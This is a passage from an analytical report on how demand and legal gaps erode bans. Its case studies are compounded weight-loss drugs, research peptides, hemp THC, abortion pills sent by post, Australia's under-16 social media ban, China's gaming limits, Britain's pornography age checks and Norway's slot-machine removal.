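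Countries where surrogacy takes place can act more easily against the providers. Greece permits altruistic surrogacy, but in October 2026 the managers of its best-known surrogacy clinic went on trial for human trafficking "on an industrial scale", according to Grotti's *Inizia in Grecia il maxiprocesso all'utero in affitto* (2026). The clinic, its records and many of the witnesses are within the Greek prosecutors' jurisdiction.

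## Gray-market medicines and supply through legal gaps

Sellers openly supply some restricted medicines within the buyer's own country, so buyers do not need to travel abroad as surrogacy clients do when clinics at home cannot serve them. The law allows the same product for a different purpose or in another state, and a business built for that legal trade can quickly supply the restricted market too.

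### Copies of weight-loss drugs

Semaglutide and tirzepatide are injected drugs that reduce appetite by imitating gut hormones, including GLP-1. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both are patented in the US, so other manufacturers can't sell ordinary generic versions there.

Compounding pharmacies are a partial exception. Compounding means mixing or altering ingredients to suit a particular patient, such as someone who is allergic to an inactive ingredient or can't swallow a pill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, does not review compounded drugs before they go on sale.

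FDLI's *FDA Is Right to Prohibit Mass Production of Unapproved GLP-1 Drugs* (2026), an opinion article by a consultant to life sciences companies, describes two types of compounder, each named after a section of federal drug law. A 503A pharmacy fills prescriptions for individual patients. A 503B outsourcing facility can make batches without prescriptions, usually for hospitals or telehealth companies, but it must register with the FDA and meet manufacturing standards.

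Neither type may normally mass-produce copies of an approved drug, but a shortage lifts that limit. The FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list in March 2022, Ozempic that August and tirzepatide that December, according to *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports* (Buntz, 2026). Telehealth companies, which connect customers with prescribers online, soon built a national business on the exception. Annual revenue at Empower, a large compounder in Houston, rose from $119 million in 2022 to $377 million in 2024, and GLP-1 drugs made up about two-thirds of its sales in the first ten months of 2024.

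Estimates of how many patients used the compounded copies differ widely. Novo put the number at 1 million in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*, and at up to 1.5 million in January 2026. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026), a survey of 5,065 adults, found that 11% were taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss and that 18% of those users had a compounded version. These figures imply about 2% of adults, or roughly 5 million people.

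Gallup's sample probably included only about 100 users of compounded drugs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Some respondents may have misidentified their drug, since 13% of users did not know whether theirs was a brand-name product. Even Novo's lower figure is large for a trade that had lost its main legal basis months earlier.

### Why the trade outlived the shortage

The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Its last grace period for compounders ended on 22 May 2025. A trade association of outsourcing facilities sued, arguing that the FDA had acted too soon, and lost.

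By then many patients relied on the copies. Wilding and colleagues (2022) found that people who stopped taking semaglutide after a trial regained two-thirds of their lost weight within a year. Patients who could not afford the brand therefore had a strong reason to keep looking for a cheaper supplier. Gallup found that 36% of people using compounded versions had switched from a brand, while 11% of brand users had switched from a compounded version. Of those who left a brand, 53% gave cost or insurance as their main reason.

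Some patients also want a more willing prescriber. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) describes a 72-year-old woman whose doctor thought the side effects of a GLP-1 drug outweighed the benefits. A telehealth site gave her a prescription after a brief questionnaire, and a compounding pharmacy supplied tirzepatide for $250 a month, compared with the $399 Lilly would have charged her.

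Sellers could still point to a lawful purpose, because a pharmacy may alter an approved drug for a patient who needs something different. McDermott's *FDA puts compounded weight loss drug advertising in its crosshairs* notes that many compounders kept selling through alternative pathways after the shortage. Some products contain added vitamin B12. A patient may have a real medical need for such a mixture, but thousands of identical prescriptions probably do not reflect that need. To prove this, the FDA has to examine each pharmacy's records and its prescribers' stated reasons.

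Defenders argue that the trade is useful as well as legal. They say compounding widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need individualised versions, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*.

Enforcement is slow because it proceeds case by case. FDA investigators inspected one Pennsylvania compounder from 12 May to 9 June 2025, but the agency did not send its warning letter, *Boothwyn Pharmacy, LLC* (2026), until the following January, and a warning letter is not itself a penalty.

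The FDA has also sent letters in batches. It sent more than 55 to online sellers on one day in September 2025 by Buntz's count, or more than 40 by McDermott's. It sent 30 more in February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*, and another 25 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). These letters mainly objected to misleading advertising, which a company can correct while continuing to sell the drug. There are also many sellers. Buntz cites a study that found 75 clinics and medical spas offering compounded GLP-1 drugs in Oklahoma and West Virginia alone.

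In September 2026 the FDA accused a major compounding pharmacy of breaking federal law by making copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*. By August 2026, Novo had filed 132 lawsuits in 40 states against sellers and won 44 permanent injunctions. The telehealth company Hims & Hers dropped a planned copy of Novo's Wegovy pill after legal threats.

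Two proposals would replace some of this case-by-case work with general rules. The FDA has proposed keeping semaglutide, tirzepatide and a third GLP-1 drug off the list of bulk ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use. In Congress, the SAFE Drugs Act would bar a 503A pharmacy from making essentially a copy of an available drug more than 20 times a month, unless the prescriber finds that a patient needs a significantly different version. Inspectors could check that limit more easily than they could judge thousands of medical reasons, but the exception for individual patients would still leave room for dispute. Pharmacy groups oppose the bill, which was still in a House committee in August 2026.

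Cheaper approved drugs may reduce demand for copies more than enforcement does. FDLI gives brand prices of $149 to $249 a month and argues that cost no longer justifies compounding. On 1 July, a temporary Medicare programme began covering certain GLP-1 drugs for eligible patients at $50 a month (HealthDay, 2026). The lowest prices do not seem to apply to every drug or dose, since Semuels's article gives a price of $399.

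### Harms from the copies

By 31 May 2026, the FDA had received 990 reports of adverse events associated with compounded semaglutide and more than 730 associated with compounded tirzepatide. Both totals had more than doubled since February 2025, when Tampa Free Press' *FDA Warns Against Unapproved, Compounded GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs* reported more than 455 and 320, respectively.

These reports do not measure how dangerous the copies are. A report does not show that the drug caused the event, many of the reported problems also occur with the approved versions, and publicity could have prompted more reports. But most compounding pharmacies are not required to report adverse events to the FDA, so the true number of events is probably higher.

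Dosing errors are easier to connect to how compounders supply the drug. Many send a vial that holds several doses, and patients have to measure each dose with a syringe. Some people have confused the units and taken ten times the intended amount. The problem was common enough that the FDA (2026) wrote to the national association of pharmacy boards about it in August. But American poison centres handled 22,966 cases involving GLP-1 drugs from 2019 to 2025, and most were accidental errors with approved products.

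Some sellers operate outside the compounding system. The FDA has found vials whose labels named pharmacies that did not exist, or real pharmacies that had not made the drug.

### Peptides sold for research

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and semaglutide is one of them. Many others have no approved medical use, but people inject them hoping to heal injuries, sleep better or slow ageing. *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking* reports that evidence in humans is limited or inconsistent for BPC-157, TB-500 and several other popular peptides.

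Laboratories can legally buy unapproved chemicals for experiments, so sellers label their vials "for research use only" or "not for human consumption". The label is false if the seller expects customers to inject the contents. The FDA has warned companies that sold semaglutide, tirzepatide and retatrutide under such labels while giving dosing instructions for people. Retatrutide, a Lilly drug, is not yet approved, and compounding pharmacies can't legally supply it.

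Research sales leave no prescription records, so the size of this market is hard to establish, and the following claims are no substitute for a survey. AJMC (2026) puts the number of Americans who rely on gray-market vials in the millions. *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026), from the campaign group Partnership for Safe Medicines, states that a growing number buy directly from Chinese manufacturers.

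Tests of the products are more informative, though they cover few samples. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers* tested three samples of semaglutide bought from websites that did not ask for a prescription. The tests found no living microbes, but one sample had a raised level of endotoxin, a bacterial residue that can cause fever. A related letter by Ashraf and colleagues (2024) in *JAMA Network Open* reported that the samples were 7% to 14% pure, although the sellers advertised 99%. They also contained 29% to 39% more semaglutide than the label stated, so even a patient who measured carefully would have taken too much.

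Three samples can't represent a whole market, but they show why buyers can't rely on a seller's certificate. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist* explains that even a genuine purity chart doesn't show how much of the drug a vial contains, how strong it is or whether it is sterile.

### How federal policy on peptides changed

In 2023 the FDA put many of these peptides in Category 2, its list of ingredients that pose significant safety risks and that pharmacies are not allowed to compound, according to Frier Levitt's *FDA to Remove 12 Popular Peptides*. In September 2025 the agency tightened control of imported GLP-1 ingredients by letting border officials stop supplies from manufacturers whose standards it had not checked.

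Policy on the other peptides then moved the other way, toward looser restrictions. In February 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who says he has used peptides, announced that about 14 of 19 restricted peptides would become available for compounding. In April the FDA said it would take 12 off Category 2 because the people who nominated them for review had withdrawn their nominations. National Law Review stressed that this did not make compounding them lawful. Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026) points out that the FDA had removed other peptides in the same way under President Biden, but its advisory panel then recommended against allowing them.

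A newly constituted panel was more favourable to peptides in July 2026. It backed six of the seven under review, although FDA scientists had advised against all of them. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called this a highly unusual move. The margins were narrow, and McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* gives the vote on BPC-157 as 8 to 6.

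On 28 October Kennedy's department announced that it did not intend to act against 503A pharmacies or doctors who compounded those six. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) justifies the decision partly by "significant interest" in the peptides and the lack of approved products. The rule stayed in place, but demand was part of the department's reason for not enforcing it.

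*5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) lists the policy's conditions: a prescription for each patient, traceable ingredients, quality tests and safety reports. Supporters argue that peptides from regulated pharmacies are safer than research vials. The consumer group Public Citizen replies that Kennedy has undermined the FDA by letting pharmacies sell drugs that nobody has shown to be safe or effective.

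The new supply may also be too small to replace the gray market. In NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026), the president of a Florida compounding company doubts that all the country's 503A pharmacies could meet demand. His firm will probably make only one of the six peptides. States may keep stricter rules, and the department can withdraw the policy if safety problems appear.

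Within a few months, the same federal department restricted copies of weight-loss drugs and relaxed the rules on peptides. One likely reason is that GLP-1 patients have an approved substitute, made by companies with patents to defend. The six peptides have no approved version, so nobody loses sales when a pharmacy makes them.

### Hemp after the 2018 Farm Bill

Congress created a legal gap when it legalised hemp in the 2018 Farm Bill. The law was meant mainly to let farmers grow hemp for fibre, seed and cannabidiol (CBD), a compound that does not intoxicate. It defined hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight, including extracts and other compounds from the plant.

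The 0.3% THC limit keeps hemp plants from being very intoxicating, but it works badly for food. A four-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of THC and stay within the limit, while many states with legal cannabis treat 5 or 10 milligrams as one serving. The legal definition of hemp also did not mention delta-8 THC, a similar intoxicant that manufacturers can make from CBD. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruling in a trademark dispute concluded that the definition, as written, included delta-8 products made from hemp.

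Petrol stations and corner shops could therefore sell intoxicating products in states where cannabis was still illegal, and federal law set no minimum age. In a national survey of final-year high school students, Harlow and colleagues (2024) found that 11% had used delta-8 in the past year. The figure was 14% in states without legal cannabis for adults and 8% in states with it, which suggests that some teenagers used delta-8 as a substitute for cannabis, although the states differ in other ways.

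Poison centres recorded 2,362 cases of exposure to delta-8 products between January 2021 and February 2022, according to the FDA, and 41% of the patients were under 18. Some were small children who had eaten what looked like ordinary sweets.

In November 2025 Congress changed the definition of hemp in the spending law that ended a government shutdown. The new definition counts all forms of THC, excludes intoxicants made outside the plant and allows at most 0.4 milligrams of THC per container. The four-gram gummy would contain 30 times that limit. Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky senator who had championed hemp in 2018, supported the change, and the Senate voted 76 to 24 to reject an attempt to remove it.

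Congress gave sellers a year to adjust, so the new definition was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. Industry allies introduced bills to delay it. By then the trade had customers, shops and, by one consultancy's estimate, $28 billion in annual sales, so closing the gap was much more disruptive than a tighter definition would have been in 2018. It is too early to tell how fully shops will comply.

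### Abortion medicines sent by post

In June 2022 the Supreme Court let states ban abortion, and about a dozen then banned it at nearly every stage of pregnancy. Most early abortions use two medicines, mifepristone and misoprostol. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 and in 2021 stopped requiring patients to collect it in person. A doctor in a state where abortion is legal could therefore prescribe it after an online consultation and have it mailed.

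Some states passed shield laws to protect doctors who do this for patients in other states. These laws bar state officials from helping another state investigate, extradite or punish a doctor for care that is legal where the doctor works. In 2022, Massachusetts became the first to extend this protection to care for patients in any state, and eight states had such laws by 2025.

The best figures come from #WeCount, a project of the Society of Family Planning, a research organisation that supports abortion rights. It asks clinics, hospitals and online services how many abortions they provided each month and estimates numbers for those that don't reply. Its count of abortions provided under shield laws to patients in states that banned abortion or restricted online prescribing rose from about 8,000 a month by December 2023 to more than 12,000 a month by the last quarter of 2024. Over a full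 year, that later rate would equal about one in eight of the 1.1 million abortions the project counted in 2024.

#WeCount includes some abortions that did not happen, because it counts each package of medicine as an abortion and some recipients do not take the pills. It also misses abortions that use medicines from outside the formal health system, such as those from volunteer networks and foreign websites. Aiken and colleagues (2024) estimated that these sources supplied almost 28,000 more packages than expected in the six months after the Supreme Court's decision. Even so, this form of evasion is better documented than almost any other, because the doctors consider their work legal and report it.

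States with abortion bans argue that an abortion happens where the patient takes the pills, so their law applies to anyone who sends them. They also argue that the Constitution requires states to respect one another's court judgments and to hand over fugitives. States with shield laws reply that doctors practise where they are licensed, that a doctor who never entered a state cannot have fled from it, and that no state has to enforce another's penalties.

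The first major test of shield laws involved a New York doctor. A Louisiana grand jury indicted her in January 2025, and a Texas court ordered her to pay more than $100,000 the next month. New York's governor refused to extradite her, and a county clerk refused to register the Texas judgment. In December 2025, Texas also began letting private citizens sue for at least $100,000 people who make, send or supply abortion pills to Texans. Louisiana sued the FDA to restore the in-person visit requirement, which would affect every state. At the end of 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether a state must honour another state's penalties against a shielded doctor.

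Abortion pills differ from research peptides because they are usually approved drugs from licensed prescribers. Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied about 6,000 patients who had abortions through online services in states where that was legal, and found that 99.8% had no serious adverse event. Opponents cite a 2025 analysis of insurance claims by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, which put the rate of serious complications at about 11%. Critics say the analysis counted events that were not serious or not caused by the drug. Opponents also argue that an online prescriber can't examine the patient or be sure that she is the person asking for the pills.

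The bans changed outcomes despite the postal supply. Bell and colleagues (2025) studied 14 states that had banned abortion completely or after about six weeks. They estimated that these states had about 22,000 more births up to the end of 2023 than they would have had without the bans, an increase of 1.7%. Shield-law prescriptions were less common for most of that period than they later became, so the effect may have shrunk since. It probably hasn't vanished, because some people don't know about the service, fear prosecution or discover the pregnancy too late to use the pills.

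## Age limits on games and social media

A game or a social network can reach a child's phone immediately, whereas abortion pills have to travel by post. The company that runs it is often based abroad and can't see who is using it. Several countries have nevertheless banned children from digital services or limited how long they may use them. These rules are the closest precedent for restrictions on AI companions, and some lawmakers want similar age checks for chatbots.

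All age limits on games and social media depend on age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The weakest method is to ask users for their date of birth. Others estimate age from a picture of the user's face, or rely on an identity document or bank records.

### What Australia requires of platforms

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Before the rule began, eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, concluded that it covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty.

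eSafety's list isn't binding. Each company must judge for itself whether the law applies to it, and unless the minister makes a rule on the point, only a court can settle a disagreement. Bluesky and Lemon8, two smaller services, decided that it did apply to them, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. At the start, the government exempted services used mainly for messaging or games. The minister has since amended the rules on coverage, and Gascoyne, Sivell and Grassi (2026), in *Social media minimum age restrictions*, write that "the net widens".

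The law is narrower than an access ban, which keeps a group of people from using a product at all. A 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in.

To win a penalty against a platform, eSafety must prove in court that the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep under-age users from having accounts. A 14-year-old having an account isn't a breach by itself. The court would consider which steps were available, how well they worked, what they cost, what other effects they had and which of them the company took. Suppose a platform could remove half its under-age accounts by scanning every user's face, but the scans would also lock out many adults by mistake. The court would have to decide whether the company should reasonably have used them. This test protects companies that make an honest effort, but it makes each case slow to prepare.

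### The first three months

eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, just before the rule took effect. It went back to about a quarter of them in March and April 2026. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave on the two occasions. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped to design the study, and outside academics reviewed it.

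The table gives the percentage of children who had used each platform in the past four weeks, and the percentage who had both used it and had their own account.

| Platform | Own account, before | Own account, after | Any use, before | Any use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| Snapchat | 28.6 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TikTok | 28.2 | 21.7 | 35.8 | 34.6 |
| Instagram | 21.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
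| Facebook | 12.4 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Any of the ten platforms | 52.4 | 42.1 | 85.9 | 81.5 |

Use fell less than account holding because most children who no longer had an account kept using the platforms. About 13% of all the children had an account before the rule but not after it. This group consisted of 10% of all the children who still used at least one platform without their own account, and 3% who had stopped. Another 20% used the platforms without an account both before and after the rule. The 81.5% figure therefore doesn't measure evasion, because much of the use it counts is lawful.

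The study has no comparison group, so it can't show exactly how much of the change the rule caused. The children were several months older at the second survey, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so account holding would probably have risen slightly without the rule. This suggests that the true effect was a little larger than the 10-point fall. But some children may have been less willing to admit to having an account after the law changed.

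The number of accounts platforms have restricted is a poor guide to the effect on children. In January 2026 eSafety said platforms had restricted 4.7 million accounts. Australia has about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, and the survey implies that they had roughly 2.7 million accounts in recent use, counting one account per child on each platform. Many of the restricted accounts must therefore have been duplicates or unused. The same caution applies to the figure from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

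Independent surveys found similar results. A University of Newcastle study followed a group of 12- to 17-year-olds from before the ban until three months after it began. It found that 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, and that about 54% of the whole group were using their own accounts (Sciberras and Banfield, *Australia's social media ban ineffective with 85 per cent online*). The study found no substantial change in the time they spent. In June, a survey by the data company Pureprofile found that 78% of under-16s still had access (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026).

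ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) cites another widely reported figure that seems much worse. In government research from March, 7 in 10 under-age children still held accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. If this refers to all children, it is hard to reconcile with the 42.1% in eSafety's later report. It fits well if it refers to those who already had accounts, because 37% of all children in the later survey held an account at both dates, which is about 70% of the 52.4% who had one at the start.

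Some children moved to other services. The share who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and use of Pinterest, which was not on eSafety's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. How often children used AI chatbots or companions did not change significantly. eSafety had earlier noted that downloads of alternative apps rose quickly without a matching rise in use.

Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. If a ban leads children to hide what they do, parents are less able to help when something goes wrong.

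### Why most accounts survived

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had been able to keep it, and let them give more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. For 37%, the account listed an age of 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had wrongly judged them old enough. Only 11% had help from a parent, and 7% used a VPN, or virtual private network, which can make someone appear to be in another country.

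The regulator, eSafety, therefore blames weak age assurance by the platforms more than determined evasion by children. In March, its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) had already described poor practices by platforms. Some prompted users who had given an age under 16 to try an age check, and some let them repeat a check they had failed. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* names Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

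Other surveys support the regulator's account, although a regulator has an interest in blaming the companies rather than the law it administers. In the Newcastle study, 66% of the adolescents had encountered an age check, and the most common kind only asked them to state their age. In Pureprofile's survey, only 31% of children had ever been asked for a face scan.

However, almost half of the children in Pureprofile's survey who had faced a scan said they had passed as over 16. Wider use of face scans would therefore not be enough on its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2024 that the best program's estimates on one set of photographs were off by an average of 3.1 years. Newer programs may do better, but if a program's errors averaged three years and followed a bell curve, it would estimate that about 30% of 14-year-olds were 16 or over. If the platform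 admitted only people who looked at least 19, about 9% of 14-year-olds would still pass, but about 70% of 17-year-olds would fail and need some other proof of age.

This problem is easier to manage when the age limit is 18. A website can ask everyone who looks under 25 for further proof, and most adults have a bank card or a driving licence, but many 16-year-olds have neither. Australian law also forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. This protects privacy, but it means platforms can't require everyone to use one of the more accurate checks.

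### Higher penalties and a challenge in court

The government responded to the poor early results by seeking stronger enforcement. The Australian Prime Minister's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* sets out a plan to raise the maximum penalty for systematic breaches from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. The bill would also let eSafety demand information from app stores and age-assurance companies as well as the platforms.

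The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, 2026). The Senate then delayed it for an eight-week inquiry (Maguire, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*, 2026). The committee backed the bill in August. *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026) describes several objections. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that eSafety could use the new powers to demand documents from parents and children. X argued that eSafety should have to meet a clear legal test before demanding information.

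When eSafety published its survey in July, it said platforms had made some improvements since March but it was still concerned about the same five. It promised a second compliance update within weeks. In August the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said enforcement action was likely, according to MLex (2026). The maximum fine was still A$49.5 million in early November.

Some of the ban's critics wanted more regulation. Greens Senator Sarah Hanson-Young argued that the platforms' algorithms were the real cause of harm, and called for a "digital duty of care" that would make companies responsible for preventing it. In November the Greens agreed to support such a law, as The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reports. Parliament passed it the same week. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) says companies could face multibillion-dollar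 fines if they fail to prevent foreseeable harm.

Australia's High Court could still end the ban. On 3 November it began hearing two constitutional challenges, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group. The constitution has no general right to free speech, but judges have found that it implies a freedom of political communication, and the Digital Freedom Project argues that the ban violates this freedom. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit also argues that it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms.

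Two 15-year-olds were originally plaintiffs but withdrew because they risked having to pay legal costs. One of them, Noah Jones, had turned 16 by the time of the hearing, so the ban no longer applied to him. An age limit rarely produces a lasting group of angry users, because the people it restricts are too young to vote and outgrow it within a few years. American Prohibition, by contrast, restricted drinkers who could vote, and it applied to them for as long as it lasted.

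### China's limits on gaming

China has restricted children's gaming for longer and far more strictly. From November 2019, its rules allowed people under 18 to play online games for 90 minutes on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday, but never between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. As in Australia, companies must enforce the limits. They have to register players under their real names and check the names against a government system.

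The largest study of the 2019 rule found no sign that it worked. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) compared play in the weeks before and after the rule took effect, using about 7 billion hours of data from 2.4 billion accounts. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a factor of two as meaningful, so they did not interpret this as a real increase.

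The study's data came only from games that used software from one company, Unity, and did not include players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and the rule stopped all of them from playing heavily, heavy play would fall by only 20%, and a rise among adults could hide that drop. The games may also have come disproportionately from smaller developers, which might have been slower to comply than the largest companies. The result is therefore good evidence that the 2019 rule did not transform Chinese gaming as a whole, but weaker evidence about its effect on children.

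Later figures on the stricter 2021 rule suggest a much larger effect. Tencent, China's biggest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. But this counts only players Tencent had identified as minors, so a child playing on an adult's account counts as an adult.

Surveys can capture some of that hidden play. Niko Partners, a research company that covers Asian games markets, estimated that the number of young gamers in China fell from 122 million in 2020 to about 83 million in 2022. It also found that about 29% of young players still played more than three hours a week, roughly the legal maximum in a week without holidays. These estimates suggest widespread evasion, but also a real fall in play. Children may under-report illegal play, so the fall may be smaller than it appears.

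China has kept its limits on minors but dropped a proposal that would have affected adults. In December 2023 the Chinese regulator published draft rules to discourage spending by players of all ages. Shares in Tencent and its rival NetEase fell sharply, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website the following month.

South Korea, by contrast, dropped its main limit on children's gaming. From 2011 its "shutdown law" barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 am. Many children later switched to games on their phones, which the law did not cover. In 2021 Microsoft's way of complying threatened to make the children's game *Minecraft* adults-only in South Korea, and complaints about this added to the pressure for repeal. The government announced the end of the law that August but kept a system that lets parents choose their children's playing hours.

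### Britain's age checks on pornography

In 2017, Britain's Parliament required pornography websites to check users' ages, but the government repeatedly delayed the requirement and dropped it in October 2019, before it took effect. A second law, the Online Safety Act 2023, has required "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025, and asking users to tick a box doesn't qualify. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

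Traffic to the largest sites fell at once. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that British visits to Pornhub dropped 47% between 24 July and 8 August. In October Pornhub's owner, Aylo, said the site's British traffic was down 77%, while Ofcom estimated that visits to pornography sites overall had fallen by almost a third, so much of the traffic Pornhub lost probably went to competitors.

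VPNs explain part of the fall, because a British visitor using one can appear in the statistics as a visitor from abroad. Ofcom reported that daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. The figures don't show users' ages or what they viewed. Many were probably adults who did not want to show identification to a pornography site.

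Most large sites complied. Ofcom said in late 2025 that the ten most popular pornography services had all introduced checks, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, £1 million for inadequate checks. But sites that ignore the rule can gain customers from those that obey it. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that under similar laws in American states, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

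When Aylo stopped accepting new British users in February 2026, it said the law had pushed people towards less regulated sites. The American evidence supports this claim, though Aylo had a reason to make it, having lost most of its visitors. The law will mainly punish the sites that comply with it if Ofcom can't enforce it against the rest.

None of the traffic figures measures children's use directly. A one-third fall in visits could mean that most children stopped, or that many adults stopped and few children did.

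### A slow start or an eroding ban

Australia's ban can hardly have eroded yet, because it had little effect in its first three months. Account holding fell by about a fifth, and the government then tried to strengthen enforcement. Under American Prohibition, by contrast, drinking fell steeply at first and recovered as enforcement weakened. Australia's ban may become more effective if platforms introduce better age checks.

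Parents' support also barely changed in eSafety's survey, with 68.6% at least somewhat supporting the restrictions before they began and 68.1% three months later. The share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. A child who believes fewer friends are on a platform has less reason to join it, so a modest early fall could grow.

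The government has compared the rule to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair in that few people expect a drinking age to stop every teenager from drinking. But a shop assistant can see a customer and ask for proof of age. Many of the children who still had accounts in early 2026 said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

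The commissioner has gone further and told Australians to expect the effects, in eSafety's words, "over generations". Slow cultural change is possible, but no survey could disprove that prediction within one parliamentary term. The regulator's explanation for the early results, weak implementation, is easier to test. If platforms start to check nearly everyone's age and most children still keep their accounts, weak implementation will no longer be enough to explain the results.

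Other governments moved toward similar limits before anyone had measured the Australian ban's effect over a full year. Denmark's main parties agreed in November 2025 to set a minimum age of 15, and France's National Assembly voted for a similar limit in January 2026. Britain has announced plans like Australia's, and New Zealand's government introduced a bill in August 2026 to ban under-16s from social media. These decisions show that bans are politically attractive, but not that they work.

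eSafety scheduled its twelve-month survey for November and December 2026, and the legal review of the ban is due to begin in 2027, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*.

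## Bans that lasted

Australia's social media ban is too new to show whether a ban on something people want can last for decades. Some older bans have lasted that long, but many of them provide little evidence about whether bans can withstand strong demand, because hardly anyone wanted the product.

### Horse meat and lawn darts

Few Americans want to eat horse, so keeping it off the market takes little effort. Caulkins explains that the government stopped paying for inspecting horse slaughterhouses, which can't operate legally without inspection, though federal law doesn't forbid eating horse meat or selling it as horse meat.

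Lawn darts were heavy, metal-tipped darts that players threw at a ring on the grass. They killed three American children and sent an estimated 6,100 people to emergency rooms over about eight years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned their sale in 1988. Families had plenty of other garden games, and no sizable illegal market appeared.

A product can also look unwanted only because a long ban has made people forget it. The best evidence of demand therefore comes from before the ban.

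### Norway's slot machines

Norwegians were spending heavily on slot machines when their government removed them. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) reports that in 2001 the country had about 19,000 machines, in places such as shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. In 2005 the machines earned 45% of all gambling revenue after prizes, and 20% to 25% of the population had played one in the past year.

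As concern about addiction grew, Norway's government decided to give the state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on machines. The more than 100 private operators fought the decision through three levels of courts and lost. The authorities banned machines from taking banknotes in July 2006 and removed the machines a year later. From 2009 Norsk Tipping installed new machines, about a fifth as many, that require a personal player card and limit losses. Norway went without street machines for only about two years, but its ban on privately run ones has lasted.

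Engebø and colleagues combined 14 years of telephone surveys of about 28,000 people to see whether players moved to other games. The table gives the estimated percentage of people who took part in each kind of gambling in the past year.

| Kind of gambling | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
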